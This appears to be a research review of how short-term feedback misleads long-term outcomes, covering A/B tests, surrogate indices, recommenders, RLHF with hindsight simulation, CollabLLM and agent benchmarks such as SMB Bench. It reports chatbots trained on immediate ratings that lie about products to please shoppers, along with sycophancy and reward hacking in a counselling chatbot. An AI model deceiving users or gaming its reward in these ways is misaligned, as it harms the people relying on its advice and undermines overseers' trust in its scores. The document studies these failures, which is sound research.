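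Sahni and Zhang concluded that users were more satisfied when they saw more ads. They inferred this from how much people used the search engine, without asking users directly. They attribute the effect to ads leading people to new websites, which search engines rank poorly until other sites link to them.

This is compatible with Google's findings, since both suggest that the usefulness of ads matters more than their number. The drop in use also took time to appear and then persisted, so a company that cut its ads and looked only at the first week might have wrongly concluded that users did not mind.

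### How often the long run reverses the short run

In most of these experiments, the effect grew or shrank over time. Sigerson and colleagues also collected cases in which the early effect was in the opposite direction from the long-term effect.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications | People spent less time on Facebook | After a year, they spent more time than the control group |
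| Facebook removed some quality rules from its ranking, including one against clickbait | After a month, people saw about 0.4% more posts and other items | After two years, they were less active |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | After three months, it was higher than in a holdout group |
| Bing deliberately gave worse search results | People put more effort into rewording their searches | They came back less often |

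The specialists thought such reversals were rare and that published accounts exaggerate them because they make good stories. Netflix researchers compared the results of 200 tests at two weeks and at two months, and the launch decision would have been the same in 95% of them. Microsoft's researchers looked for an experiment in which a clear result later became a clear result in the opposite direction, and found none.

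This is good evidence that short tests are not generally worthless. But two months is short compared with the Pandora experiment, and companies tend to stop tests early when the results are very bad, so few harmful changes get a long test. The known reversals also tend to fall in a few areas, especially content quality. Many random errors would cancel out, but if short tests repeatedly favour clickbait, a company could approve a long series of small changes that each raise activity and end up with a site people trust less. That would be drift, though each case in the table covers a single change or policy rather than such a series.

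### The surrogate index

A company that cannot wait a year can try to predict the outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, proposed combining several early measurements into one forecast. The procedure has three steps:

1. Take older data on people whose long-term outcomes are already known, and fit a model that predicts those outcomes from early measurements.
2. Use the model to predict the long-term outcome of each person in the new experiment.
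3. Compare the average prediction for the treated group with the average for the control group.

Athey and colleagues used a job-training programme in California as their example. They could have used employment in the first six quarters to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from waiting for the actual outcomes. The estimate can be more precise because it leaves out later changes in employment that are unrelated to the training.

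*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind the method. The experiment must assign treatment fairly, for example at random. The link between early measurements and later outcomes must be the same in the old data and the new experiment. Most importantly, among people with the same early measurements and background, whether someone received the treatment must not help predict their long-term outcome, a condition statisticians call surrogacy.

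Suppose a video site wants to know whether autoplaying the next video will keep people subscribed. In its old data, 60% of heavy viewers in the first week were still subscribers a year later, compared with 40% of light viewers. This was only because heavy viewers had more free time. Autoplay turns some light viewers into heavy viewers without giving them more free time.

| Per 100 users | Without autoplay | With autoplay |
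|---|---|---|
| Heavy viewers in the first week | 30 | 50 |
| Light viewers in the first week | 70 | 50 |
| Predicted subscribers after a year | 46 | 50 |
| Actual subscribers after a year | 46 | 46 |

The index predicts four extra subscribers, but autoplay adds none. The 20 new heavy viewers still have a 40% chance of staying, so only 26 of the 50 heavy viewers with autoplay remain, or 52%, compared with 60% without it. Surrogacy fails because a heavy viewer's chance of staying depends on whether autoplay produced the viewing. If autoplay also annoyed people so much that two cancelled, the index would still predict a gain of four when the true effect was a loss of two. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that hidden causes such as free time can make the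 forecast wrong even if the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the early measurements.

Using the index as a target can make it less accurate. One specialist at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop gave the example of a company that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60. A team could then send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise day-7 activity without making anyone more likely to stay. The index can also give a false sense of certainty, because its margin of error doesn't include the risk that its assumptions are wrong.

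Forecasting long-term outcomes with a surrogate index sometimes works. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the index's forecasts with 18 months of actual revenue. After the first month, the forecast effects were indistinguishable from the real ones. Targeting people by the index also worked better than targeting them by revenue over one to six months, which had no detectable benefit. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concluded that, at Netflix, the benefit of running more, shorter tests outweighed the extra reliability of waiting for long-term results.

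Sigerson and colleagues found that specialists often preferred a simpler method, such as using the current effect on daily use to predict the effect in six months. This method is easy to explain and hard to improve on. For a more elaborate index, they preferred to use data from past long experiments rather than observational records of user behaviour. In Pandora's data, methods based on such records sometimes got even the direction of an effect wrong. But few companies have run enough long experiments to build an index from them, and every index needs to be checked against at least some long experiments.

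### Recommenders that aim for the long term

Online platforms increasingly optimise their recommendations for whether people come back. The Japanese job site Wantedly Visit used to show recruiters the candidates most likely to produce a match. Much of the recruiters' attention went to candidates who already had plenty, while those with few matches tended to leave. In *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026) tested a ranking that moved suitable candidates up the list if they had received fewer than three recent messages from recruiters. Over four weeks in late 2025, the odds that a candidate stopped logging in were about 4% lower under the new ranking. If the ranking had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in eight, so the result is encouraging at most. Many candidates were also shown to recruiters in both groups, which makes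 any real effect harder to detect.

Larger platforms can detect much smaller changes. Pinterest trained its recommender to take account of whether people return to the items they save. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that in a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited items rose by 0.95% to 1.42%, with larger gains over seven days than on the same day. The Chinese video platform Kuaishou tested a system that gives weight to lasting relationships between viewers and video makers. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The paper says a gain of about 0.02% represents millions of additional active users, but that would require a platform with around ten billion users.

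In this work, "long-term" can mean as little as a week. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) reports a gain in "long-term retention" on a short-video platform from a seven-day experiment. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) also uses a seven-day measure, although its system learns from satisfaction questionnaires and raised both reported satisfaction and viewing. These results are useful for choosing between two recommenders, but they can't show whether people will feel the same after a year. At Pandora, the first week would have revealed almost nothing about the final effect.

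Even retention over several years is a proxy for what users gain. By this measure, Wantedly does better when a candidate searches for months without success than when they find a good job and never log in again. Asking people how much money they would accept to give up a service comes closer to measuring its value, but someone who finds Facebook hard to stop using may also demand a high price. Researchers can instead ask users about their well-being, as some follow-up studies of AI assistants do. Users' choices in a short test can be a particularly poor guide to what they gain when a product flatters them. OpenAI, for example, had favourable A/B tests of its flattering 2025 GPT-4o update before releasing it.

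## Experiments on training chatbots with immediate and delayed feedback

An A/B test can measure how much users like a chatbot's bad advice, but it can't identify which part of the training produced that advice. Researchers who train chatbots themselves can investigate the cause by giving one copy of a model immediate feedback and another copy delayed feedback, then comparing their advice.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training chatbots that advise shoppers. One copy learned from ratings people gave at the end of the conversation, as in ordinary RLHF. The other learned from ratings people gave after seeing a simulation of what happened after the purchase, a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

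### Ratings that rest on a forecast

A shopper who rates a chatbot right after talking to it doesn't yet know whether its advice was good. The rating depends on how the shopper expects the purchase to turn out, and much of the information behind that expectation came from the chatbot. The chatbot can therefore earn a higher rating by giving better advice or by making the shopper more optimistic.

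Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, the product list doesn't give the resolution of the cheapest set, and half of such sets are 8K. A correct purchase scores 1 and a wrong one −1. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know the resolution, the shopper's forecast for the cheapest set is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. If the chatbot insists that the set is 8K and leaves the shopper 95% sure, the forecast rises to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90, although the true expected value is still 0. Training that rewards the chatbot for a higher forecast therefore rewards it for lying about what it knows.

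Hindsight feedback is based on the outcome of a purchase instead of the shopper's forecast. Liang and colleagues use a language model as a "world model" to simulate what the shopper finds after buying, and they keep the chatbot's claims from influencing that outcome, for instance by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. In the example, half the simulated shoppers who buy the cheap set discover that it is not 8K, whatever the chatbot told them, so raising their hopes no longer increases the chatbot's reward. The chatbot can still increase its reward by advising the shopper to buy a more suitable set.

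Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the world model is inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot says. They are right about the forecast, but an inaccurate simulator can still do harm. If it makes 70% of the unlabelled sets 8K when only 50% are, buying one appears to be worth 0.4 on average. If exaggerating were the only way to get hesitant shoppers to buy, the chatbot would then get more reward by exaggerating.

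They also prove how much a longer look ahead helps. Suppose the rewards at any step can differ by at most D. A rater who sees the first N steps after the conversation can then misjudge the difference between two chatbots by at most

γ^(N+1) × D / (1 − γ).

If γ = 0.9 and D = 1, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, 3.1 with ten steps and 0.05 with fifty. The proof assumes that the rater sees what would really have happened, so it does not show how far a poor simulation could mislead the rater.

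### One television, three possible scores

In the experiment, each shop offered three versions of a product, with a price and eight features for each. The chatbot had the full list, and the shopper had to ask it about their one requirement. Liang and colleagues scored the result with a measure they call true utility.

| What the shopper does | Utility |
|---|---|
| Buys nothing | 0 |
| Buys an item that fails the requirement | −1 |
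| Buys an item that meets the requirement | Lowest price of any item that meets it, divided by the price paid |

One shopper wanted the cheapest 8K television. Options A and C had 8K resolution and cost $1,860 and $1,438, respectively. Option B cost $1,010, but its resolution was not specified. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings correctly reported that A and C were 8K, but then recommended B as the most affordable 8K set. The shopper bought B, which gives a utility of −1 if an unspecified resolution counts as a failure.

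The chatbot that had learned from hindsight recommended C, which gave a utility of 1,438/1,438 = 1. Buying A would also have met the requirement, but at a higher price, giving a utility of 1,438/1,860 = 0.77.

### What training did to the advice

Liang and colleagues ran their main experiment on Llama-2-7B, a small open model. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose steadily and utility fell. The table shows the averages at the end of training, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

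| Feedback during training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by a much larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Since no purchase can score below −1, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated shoppers bought something that did not meet their requirement. The shoppers were almost perfectly satisfied, but on average they would have done better to buy nothing.

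These figures come from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which the model keeps producing new answers and a reward model scores them. The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model to fit a fixed set of comparisons. With immediate feedback, DPO ended at a utility of −0.51, significantly better than PPO, probably because a model that keeps trying new answers finds more ways to please the rater. Hindsight feedback brought utility to 0.18 under both methods.

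The pattern was similar when the chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses. Liang and colleagues also tested the general honesty of chatbots trained only on shopping. On one set of tests for made-up information, average accuracy was 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after immediate feedback and 0.50 after hindsight feedback. The effect on sycophancy was much smaller. A measure of how far answers shift to suit a user's stated preferences went from 0.685 to 0.700 with immediate feedback and to 0.667 with hindsight feedback. This is slight evidence that hindsight feedback makes a chatbot less sycophantic on tasks other than shopping.

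### Two hundred human shoppers

Every shopper and rater in that training was a language model. To see how people would react, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants online and randomly gave each a chatbot trained with either immediate or delayed feedback, this time based on Llama-3-8B. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers used that choice to measure regret.

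| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings were practically useless for choosing between the two chatbots. They were slightly higher for the one whose customers later lost more than a point of satisfaction and returned most of their purchases. Among people who used that chatbot, the researchers detected no link between initial satisfaction and the quality of the purchase.

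The study is a good test of whether people notice bad advice as they receive it, but a weaker test of how they would behave over time. Participants spent about five minutes on an imaginary purchase with somebody else's requirement, and the chatbots' replies came from a prepared set. Participants also learned the outcome moments after deciding, whereas someone who buys a real television may take weeks to notice a fault and may have forgotten the advice by then. Studies that follow real users over weeks can address some of these limitations.

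The models were also small and are now old, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to current chatbots. In a check on the simulated raters, 30 people judged each of ten pairs of conversations, and the simulated rater's choice matched the majority's all ten times. This is encouraging, but a simulated rater that matched the majority only three times in four would still match all ten about once in 18 tries.

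### Time or information

Hindsight may have helped mainly because it gave the rater the facts, rather than because the feedback was delayed. The claim that option B had 8K resolution was unsupported when the chatbot made it, so a rater with the product list could have marked it down immediately, without any simulation of later events. For this kind of lie, a company could get much of the benefit of hindsight by paying for better-informed raters.

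The case for hindsight feedback is stronger when nobody could know the answer at the time, as with a business plan that may fail next year. But the simulator then has no product list to draw on, so it has to predict how customers and competitors will behave, and any errors in those predictions carry over into the training.

Raters can also miss false claims after the purchase. In another test, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them for $950 and option B for $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot told the shopper that only A qualified. The shopper bought A, for a utility of 770/950 = 0.81, and would have found that its racks adjusted as promised. The results above use "partial hindsight", in which buyers learn about the item they bought but not the ones they rejected, so their ratings do not penalise lies about rejected items.

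Liang and colleagues also tested "oracle hindsight", which reveals all the information about the options, and found that satisfaction and utility rose together. Otto and Love's players made worse choices after hearing what they had missed, but they heard only about immediate payments, whereas Liang and colleagues' raters learned how good each purchase would have been.

### Rewarding a reply for the conversation that follows

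Hindsight feedback takes into account what happens after a conversation ends. Ordinary RLHF usually leaves this out, along with a reply's effects on the rest of the conversation. A clarifying question therefore looks like a poor answer, because it doesn't immediately give the user what they asked for. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of training leads chatbots to guess what a user wants when they should ask.

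Their method, CollabLLM, estimates a reply's reward from the turns that could come after it:

1. The chatbot writes a reply.
2. A second model plays the user, with a goal that the chatbot cannot see, and the two continue the conversation for up to two more turns. The researchers repeat this three times.
3. They score each of the three conversations as a whole.
4. The average score becomes the reward for the original reply.

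The score for a conversation is

task success − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement.

Task success measures the final product, for example whether a program passes its tests. Length is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and λ is the penalty per token. In the programming task λ is 0.0005, so a conversation of 1,400 tokens loses 0.7. Another language model rates engagement on a scale from 0 to 1.

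In one case, a user asked for a function to split a text file into words. Reply A was a complete program, but it also put everything in lower case and deleted common words, which the user had not asked for. Reply B asked how the user wanted to split the text and handle errors. A judge scoring immediate helpfulness preferred A because it looked more complete. Both replies scored zero on task success alone, since A's program was wrong and B had no program yet. When the researchers simulated two more turns, B scored much higher, because the chatbot used the user's answers to write a program that passed every test.

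Wu and colleagues also trained versions of the chatbot with the same three-part score but no simulated turns. On a document-writing task, these versions produced documents less like the one the user had in mind, used more text and were less engaging. Of all the experiments in this area, this comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the horizon, because the parts of the score stay the same and only the number of simulated turns changes.

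The table compares the full method with the original Llama-3.1-8B and with the same model told to ask questions. All users here are simulated.

| Measure | Original model | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the document the user wanted | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct answers to hard mathematics problems | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

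Wu and colleagues summarise these results as an average improvement of 18.5% over the better of the two alternatives. In programming, the improvement amounts to two more successes in every hundred attempts. Engagement rose more, by 46.3% on average, but this is less surprising because the chatbot had trained on an engagement score.

CollabLLM also learned to ask for clarification when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, compared with 16% for the original model. But it answered clear questions directly only 72% of the time, down from 90%. A user who wants a quick fact may notice this decline more than the improvement on ambiguous questions.

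In one study, 201 people each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three chatbots, over at least eight turns. Those who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original model and finished in 10.4% less time. Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of CollabLLM rose. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". None of the participants used a version that had gone through the same training with immediate rewards, so the results do not show that people preferred CollabLLM because of its longer horizon.

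Rewarding a reply for later turns also creates an incentive for the model to influence what the user says in them. The model could increase its reward by asking useful questions or by steering the user towards a goal that is easier to meet. The risk of such steering is one reason to use MONA, a method that avoids training on outcomes.

### How realistic the simulated user has to be

CollabLLM's simulated user is a language model instructed to be vague, make occasional mistakes and stay in character. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether training with this kind of simulated user prepares a chatbot for real people. They trained several copies of one small model on conversations of up to five turns and changed only the simulated user. One copy trained with a model told to play a person, and another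 with a model that the researchers had further trained on real people's messages to chatbots.

Both copies learned to earn higher rewards from their training partners. But in a study with 283 participants, people preferred the copy trained with the actor to the untrained original 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the copy trained with the more realistic user to the original 58% of the time. The actor was too cooperative and predictable, so its chatbot had little practice with people who skip steps or lose patience.

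Giving the actor a personality helped somewhat, but replacing it with a larger model did not. The choice of simulated user mattered most for open-ended work such as creative writing, and made no clear difference in mathematics or programming, where success depends more on getting the answer right.

CollabLLM pleased real users after training with an actor, so actors can be useful. Its users were working towards a particular document, and the actor had a complete document as its goal, which may have kept its behaviour realistic. Suh and colleagues' result is still a reason for caution about simulating a longer future. Each further turn depends on the simulated user's previous ones, so small departures from real behaviour can build up, especially over a longer horizon.

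### Learning at two speeds

Companies with real users could wait for real long-term results instead of using simulation, but those results are scarce. A video service gets many clicks a day from a keen viewer but only one decision a month about whether to renew. Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025), in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, propose learning at two levels. The lower level learns a set of reasonable behaviours from the plentiful short-term feedback, and the upper level uses the scarce long-term feedback only to choose among them.

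This eases the credit-assignment problem by greatly reducing how much the system must learn from long-term results. In the researchers' numerical example, a system has 50 settings to learn, and short-term feedback is enough to get 49 of them right. Learning only the last one from long-term results takes about 98% fewer long-term observations than learning all 50 that way.

Rastogi and colleagues tested the method on five-turn conversations with a simulated user, who was either a child who wanted to avoid harmful content or an expert who wanted accurate and relevant answers. The lower level was a chatbot that could give more weight to being harmless or to being helpful. The upper level learned from a verdict on the whole conversation and set the weights at 80/20 in favour of one or the other.

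Optimising each reply separately made the conversation as a whole worse. Some of the replies that did harm were acceptable as answers to a single question. The two-level method was judged best for both kinds of user, while each alternative suited only one.

This is a clear but small example of the conflict, since the upper level only had to match two options to two kinds of user. The two levels also had different judges. A small model rated the usefulness and quality of each reply, and a much larger one rated whether the user would be satisfied with all five turns. Some of the conflict between the short and long term may therefore be a disagreement between two models that were given different questions. A fairer test would use the larger model for both ratings.

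### When both horizons lead to the same tricks

These methods all assume that the later judgement is sound. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when it is not. The researchers, several of them at the company Sword Health, trained a chatbot to act as a counsellor, using a reward model that predicted which replies clinical psychologists would prefer. They checked the chatbot against a separate benchmark, in which AI judges rate whole counselling sessions with simulated patients on a scale from 1 to 6.

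The chatbot was first trained on one reply at a time. The reward model's score rose throughout, but the benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The chatbot had picked up habits that the reward model scored highly and that were fine in a single reply, but tiresome when repeated in every one. By the end, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start. Many replies asked several questions at once or gave the patient a list of options.

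Training on several turns might have corrected this. The reward model's input would include the chatbot's earlier replies, so it might give a lower score to the fourth "Okay" in a row. Baldo and colleagues therefore had the chatbot write up to four replies to a simulated patient, and rewarded the whole exchange with the average of the replies' scores. As before, the benchmark score rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and the chatbot learned some of the same tricks, including the piled-up questions and the menus.

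Lengthening the horizon changes which replies share the credit, but a flaw that the reward model favours still raises the average reward by the same amount. If the reward model gives an extra point to any reply with a certain flaw, a conversation with that flaw in all four replies also averages an extra point. The experiment doesn't count against hindsight feedback or CollabLLM, because the reward still measured how good each reply looked when the chatbot gave it, and nobody checked whether the patient was better off at the end.

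Baldo and colleagues had more success when they corrected the reward. Every five training steps, a large language model read 32 recent replies, looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and wrote a rule against at most one of them. A smaller model then checked every reply and took 0.5 off the reward for each rule it broke. With one-reply training, the final benchmark score was 3.80 with the penalties and 3.37 without them. Two other AI judges also found a clear improvement, so the chatbot had become a better counsellor without a longer horizon. The penalties also helped in multi-turn training.

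In a one-off attempt to repair the reward model, the researchers added about 15,000 comparisons targeting the known tricks to its original 30,000, retrained it, and restarted the chatbot's training. The new reward model was no more accurate on ordinary test cases, and the chatbot learned to exploit it in mostly new ways.

If human raters favour agreement, a reward model that learns from them can favour it too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that flaws in human feedback can lead a model to put agreement ahead of accuracy.

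Multi-turn training can work well when the reward measures the right thing. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on conversations such as one between a house seller and a buyer. They measured deception by how far the buyer's beliefs about the house ended up from the truth, and rewarded the chatbot for keeping that distance small. This reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other chatbots trained to follow instructions, though it is unclear from this comparison how much of the reduction came from using several turns. The method also requires a fixed list of facts, such as the features of a house, that a judge can compare with the listener's beliefs, and no such list exists for a counsellor's patient.

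## Tests of AI agents whose early decisions have later costs

An AI agent that buys stock for a shop every morning, or keeps adding features to the same program, has to work with the results of its earlier decisions, whereas a chatbot that recommends the wrong television never has to deal with the buyer again. Researchers can therefore check whether the agent takes small gains early that cause it problems later.

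An agent might make an early decision with later costs because it fails to foresee them, or because it foresees them and doesn't act to avoid them. Its developer may also have trained it with a reward that never counted such costs. Agents write notes and explain their reasoning, so a test can often distinguish a failure to foresee from a failure to act. The test can't show how the developer rewarded the model, so a poor result is rarely evidence that a short training horizon caused it.

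### A wholesaler that can lose its customers

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes of Oro AI, 2026) introduced SMB Bench, a simulated wholesale business in which an AI agent buys the fruit and vegetables for 90 days. The business sells to walk-in shoppers and to six regular customers, such as restaurants. Each morning the agent starts a new conversation, reads the business's records and its own notes, and orders from suppliers.

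Some costs of a bad order are hard to see. When a shelf is empty, the records show low sales even though shoppers wanted more. A regular customer that receives less than it ordered may order less over the following weeks. The agent can protect a customer by switching on "cover", a standing instruction to buy any missing goods at a local market. These goods cost about 2.5 times the wholesale price, and buying them uses up cash the business needs for later stock.

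Each of six businesses comes in three versions, which makes 18 tasks.

| Version | After a short delivery | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Customers order as before | Unchanged |
| Customer loss | Customers order less in later weeks | Unchanged |
| Supplier shock | Customers order less in later weeks | The cheapest one becomes unreliable from day 21 |

In the two harsher versions, a customer whose deliveries are 10% short for three weeks cuts its orders by two-thirds. On the first morning, the agent sees the same information in all three versions, so it can't tell which one it is in. If it becomes more careful only in versions where customers are leaving, it is probably responding to what has happened.

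The score is the change in the business's value over the whole quarter. It includes a deduction for sales that the business is likely to lose in the following 28 days because of earlier short deliveries, so an agent gains little by neglecting customers in the final week.

For comparison, the researchers wrote a short program with a fixed buying rule. It estimates demand from the last 14 days, allowing for hours when the shelf was empty, and orders enough to last until the next delivery plus a day and a half. Unlike most players of the beer game, it counts goods already on order. It keeps no notes, and its rule never changes, even when customers leave.

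Only three of the 16 models earned more than the rule on average. The table shows those three and some of the others.

| Buyer | Normal quarters | Other quarters | All 18 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10,145 | $6,551 | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $9,346 | $6,881 | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $12,545 | $4,640 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $10,051 | $4,592 | $6,412 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,401 | −$3,340 | $907 |
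| Grok 4.7 | $5,711 | −$9,939 | −$4,722 |

Claude Opus 5.5 bought almost as well as the rule when short deliveries had no later cost, but it lost money when they did. A scripted expert that covers every customer from the first day earned $10,795, more than any of the models.

### Noticing a problem without acting on it

Bansal and colleagues examined the notes and decisions of nine models more closely. In 136 cases a model wrote a numerical forecast of demand for a product, and in 107 of those it stocked less than 60% of its own forecast. GPT-6 Astra wrote that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days in a row, but it kept ordering too little, and broccoli ran out on nine of the next ten days.

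The researchers then took 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written in its notes, after a shortage, that it needed more stock. The models had raised their orders in only eight of them. When the researchers replayed these episodes with the missing orders added, the result for the quarter improved by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales. The models had correctly identified what to do, so foresight was not the problem. They behaved like the volunteers in the coin game who kept pressing a key they knew slowed everything down.

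The nine models also played 323 quarters in which short deliveries reduced later orders. In 69 of these (21.4%), the model wrote that its own short deliveries had reduced orders. In 12 of the 323 (3.7%), it also extended cover to all six customers within three mornings. Grok 4.7 wrote that its short deliveries had reduced orders in 26 quarters, but did not act on it in time in any of them.

The 3.7% figure makes the models look worse than they were. By day 14, Gemini 4 Argon had covered everything, and GPT-6 Astra had covered 93.5% of what its regular customers bought. An agent that prevents short deliveries has no falling orders to explain and little cover left to add. A model may also recognise a link without writing it down. Models that had identified the cause in writing acted promptly only about one time in six, which is more telling.

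In other quarters the model misjudged the cause. On day 33, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed falling orders on outside demand, and it did not switch on cover until day 71. Grok 4.7 found no sign in eight days of records that short deliveries reduced orders, and decided to leave cover off until it saw one. It reached the same conclusion in a normal quarter, where it was right, and in the customer-loss version of the same business, where orders from unprotected customers fell to between 11% and 20% of their usual level. Eight days is too short to rule out an effect that builds up over weeks, and most of the orders had gone by the time the effect was clear.

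In one run, Gemini 4 Argon identified the cause much sooner. It had covered two customers on day 2 and left four without cover, which gave it a control group and made credit assignment easy. On day 10 it saw that the two covered customers were ordering as much as ever, while orders from the other four had roughly halved. It covered those four that morning.

Comparing the matched quarters also showed that some apparent learning was false. Claude Fable 5.1 increased its cover by 13 percentage points between day 14 and day 88 of the customer-loss quarters, but by 26 points in the normal quarters, where no customers were leaving, so the first increase is not evidence that it learned from losing customers. None of the nine models increased cover more in customer-loss quarters than in normal ones by a statistically significant margin.

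### Rewarding one onion order at a time

Bansal and colleagues also tried to train an agent to buy better. They began with a single skill, restocking onions while allowing for sales lost to empty shelves. They scored each morning's onion order separately against the fixed buying rule, which avoided the credit-assignment problem.

Training reliably raised the agent's score for single decisions on the business where it practised, but the value of the business fell over the full 90 days. The improvement did not carry over to businesses the agent had not seen.

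The researchers traced the failure to effects outside the onion order:

- Suppliers charge a dispatch fee unless the whole truckload reaches a minimum weight, so the right amount of onions depends on what else the agent orders.
- Stock from one morning ages and affects how much the business must discount or throw away later.
- Onions use the same cash as every other purchase, including emergency cover.

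The score favoured large orders of one product. In early prototypes, the warehouse turned away up to 306 cases in a quarter.

This is direct evidence that training on isolated decisions can raise the score and harm the business, though the researchers do not report how far the business's value fell. It is weaker evidence that the short horizon caused the harm, because the onion score ignored the other products on the same truck as well as later days. Scoring the whole morning's order might have removed part of the problem, even if the score still ignored later days.

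### Training on the rest of the quarter

In a later attempt, the reward depended on how the quarter ended. The training worked as follows:

1. The researchers took an earlier run by a strong model, chose a morning between day 60 and day 85, and restored the business exactly as it had been.
2. The model in training finished the quarter four times from that morning.
3. Each attempt earned 1 if it ended with more profit than the original run, and 0 if it did not.
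4. The training made the decisions in each attempt more or less likely, with a weight of (reward − average reward) / average reward.

If one of the four attempts succeeds, the average reward is 0.25, so the success gets a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3 and each failure gets −1. If all four succeed or all four fail, the model learns nothing from that morning. The four attempts share the same past and the same later random events, so differences in profit come from the model's choices.

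The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, in this way for four rounds, with 64 attempts in all. They then tested the trained and untrained versions on a business neither had seen, giving both the same instructions.

| Result on the test business | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Times per quarter it switched cover off again | 5.8 | 1.0 |
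| Quarters with a loss above $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| How often it recognised that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |

Training hardly changed what the model detected, but it made the model keep its protective measures in place. The profit gain of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be due to chance. On the business the researchers had used to choose between versions, the trained and untrained models did about equally well. The instructions told both to cover every customer from the first day. The trained model had therefore become better at following a warning about a delayed cost, but the test did not show whether it could discover such a cost on its own.

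With cover kept on, the trained model spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra, because it held less than a day's stock on average while deliveries took 1.3 days. In five of the 12 quarters, the business at some point had too little cash to pay for the cover. The low stock probably came from another of the researchers' instructions, which was to hold only what the business could sell before it had to cut the price. That instruction guarded against spoilage, which cost just $488, but contributed to the much larger cost of emergency purchases.

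The two training attempts differed in task and kind of reward as well as in horizon, so they are not a fair test of short against long horizons. A fair test would train identical copies on the same mornings and change only how many later days count toward the reward, much as CollabLLM varied only the number of simulated turns.

### Programs that agents must extend

Software developers face a similar choice between a quick solution and one that will be easy to change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 programming problems divided into a total of 196 stages, called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives new requirements and the code it wrote earlier, but not the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests or the requirements still to come.

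In one problem, the agent has to build a code search tool. The tool needs to handle only Python files at first, but must also handle JavaScript and C++ at the second checkpoint, and Go, Rust and Java at the fifth. An agent that writes Python's rules into every part of the program will pass the first checkpoint but then have to rewrite much of the program to support the other languages.

Orlanski and colleagues measured how far a program's complexity had piled up in a few large functions, which they call erosion. A function is a named block of code that does one job. Its cyclomatic complexity, CC, is the number of independent paths through it, which is roughly one more than the number of decisions it contains. Each function gets a mass:

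mass = CC × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 21, 100 lines and a mass of 210, and five small ones, each with a CC of 4, 16 lines and a mass of 16. Its erosion is 210/290, or 0.72. If the agent splits the big function into four, each with a CC of 6, erosion drops to zero, although the program still has just as many decision points.

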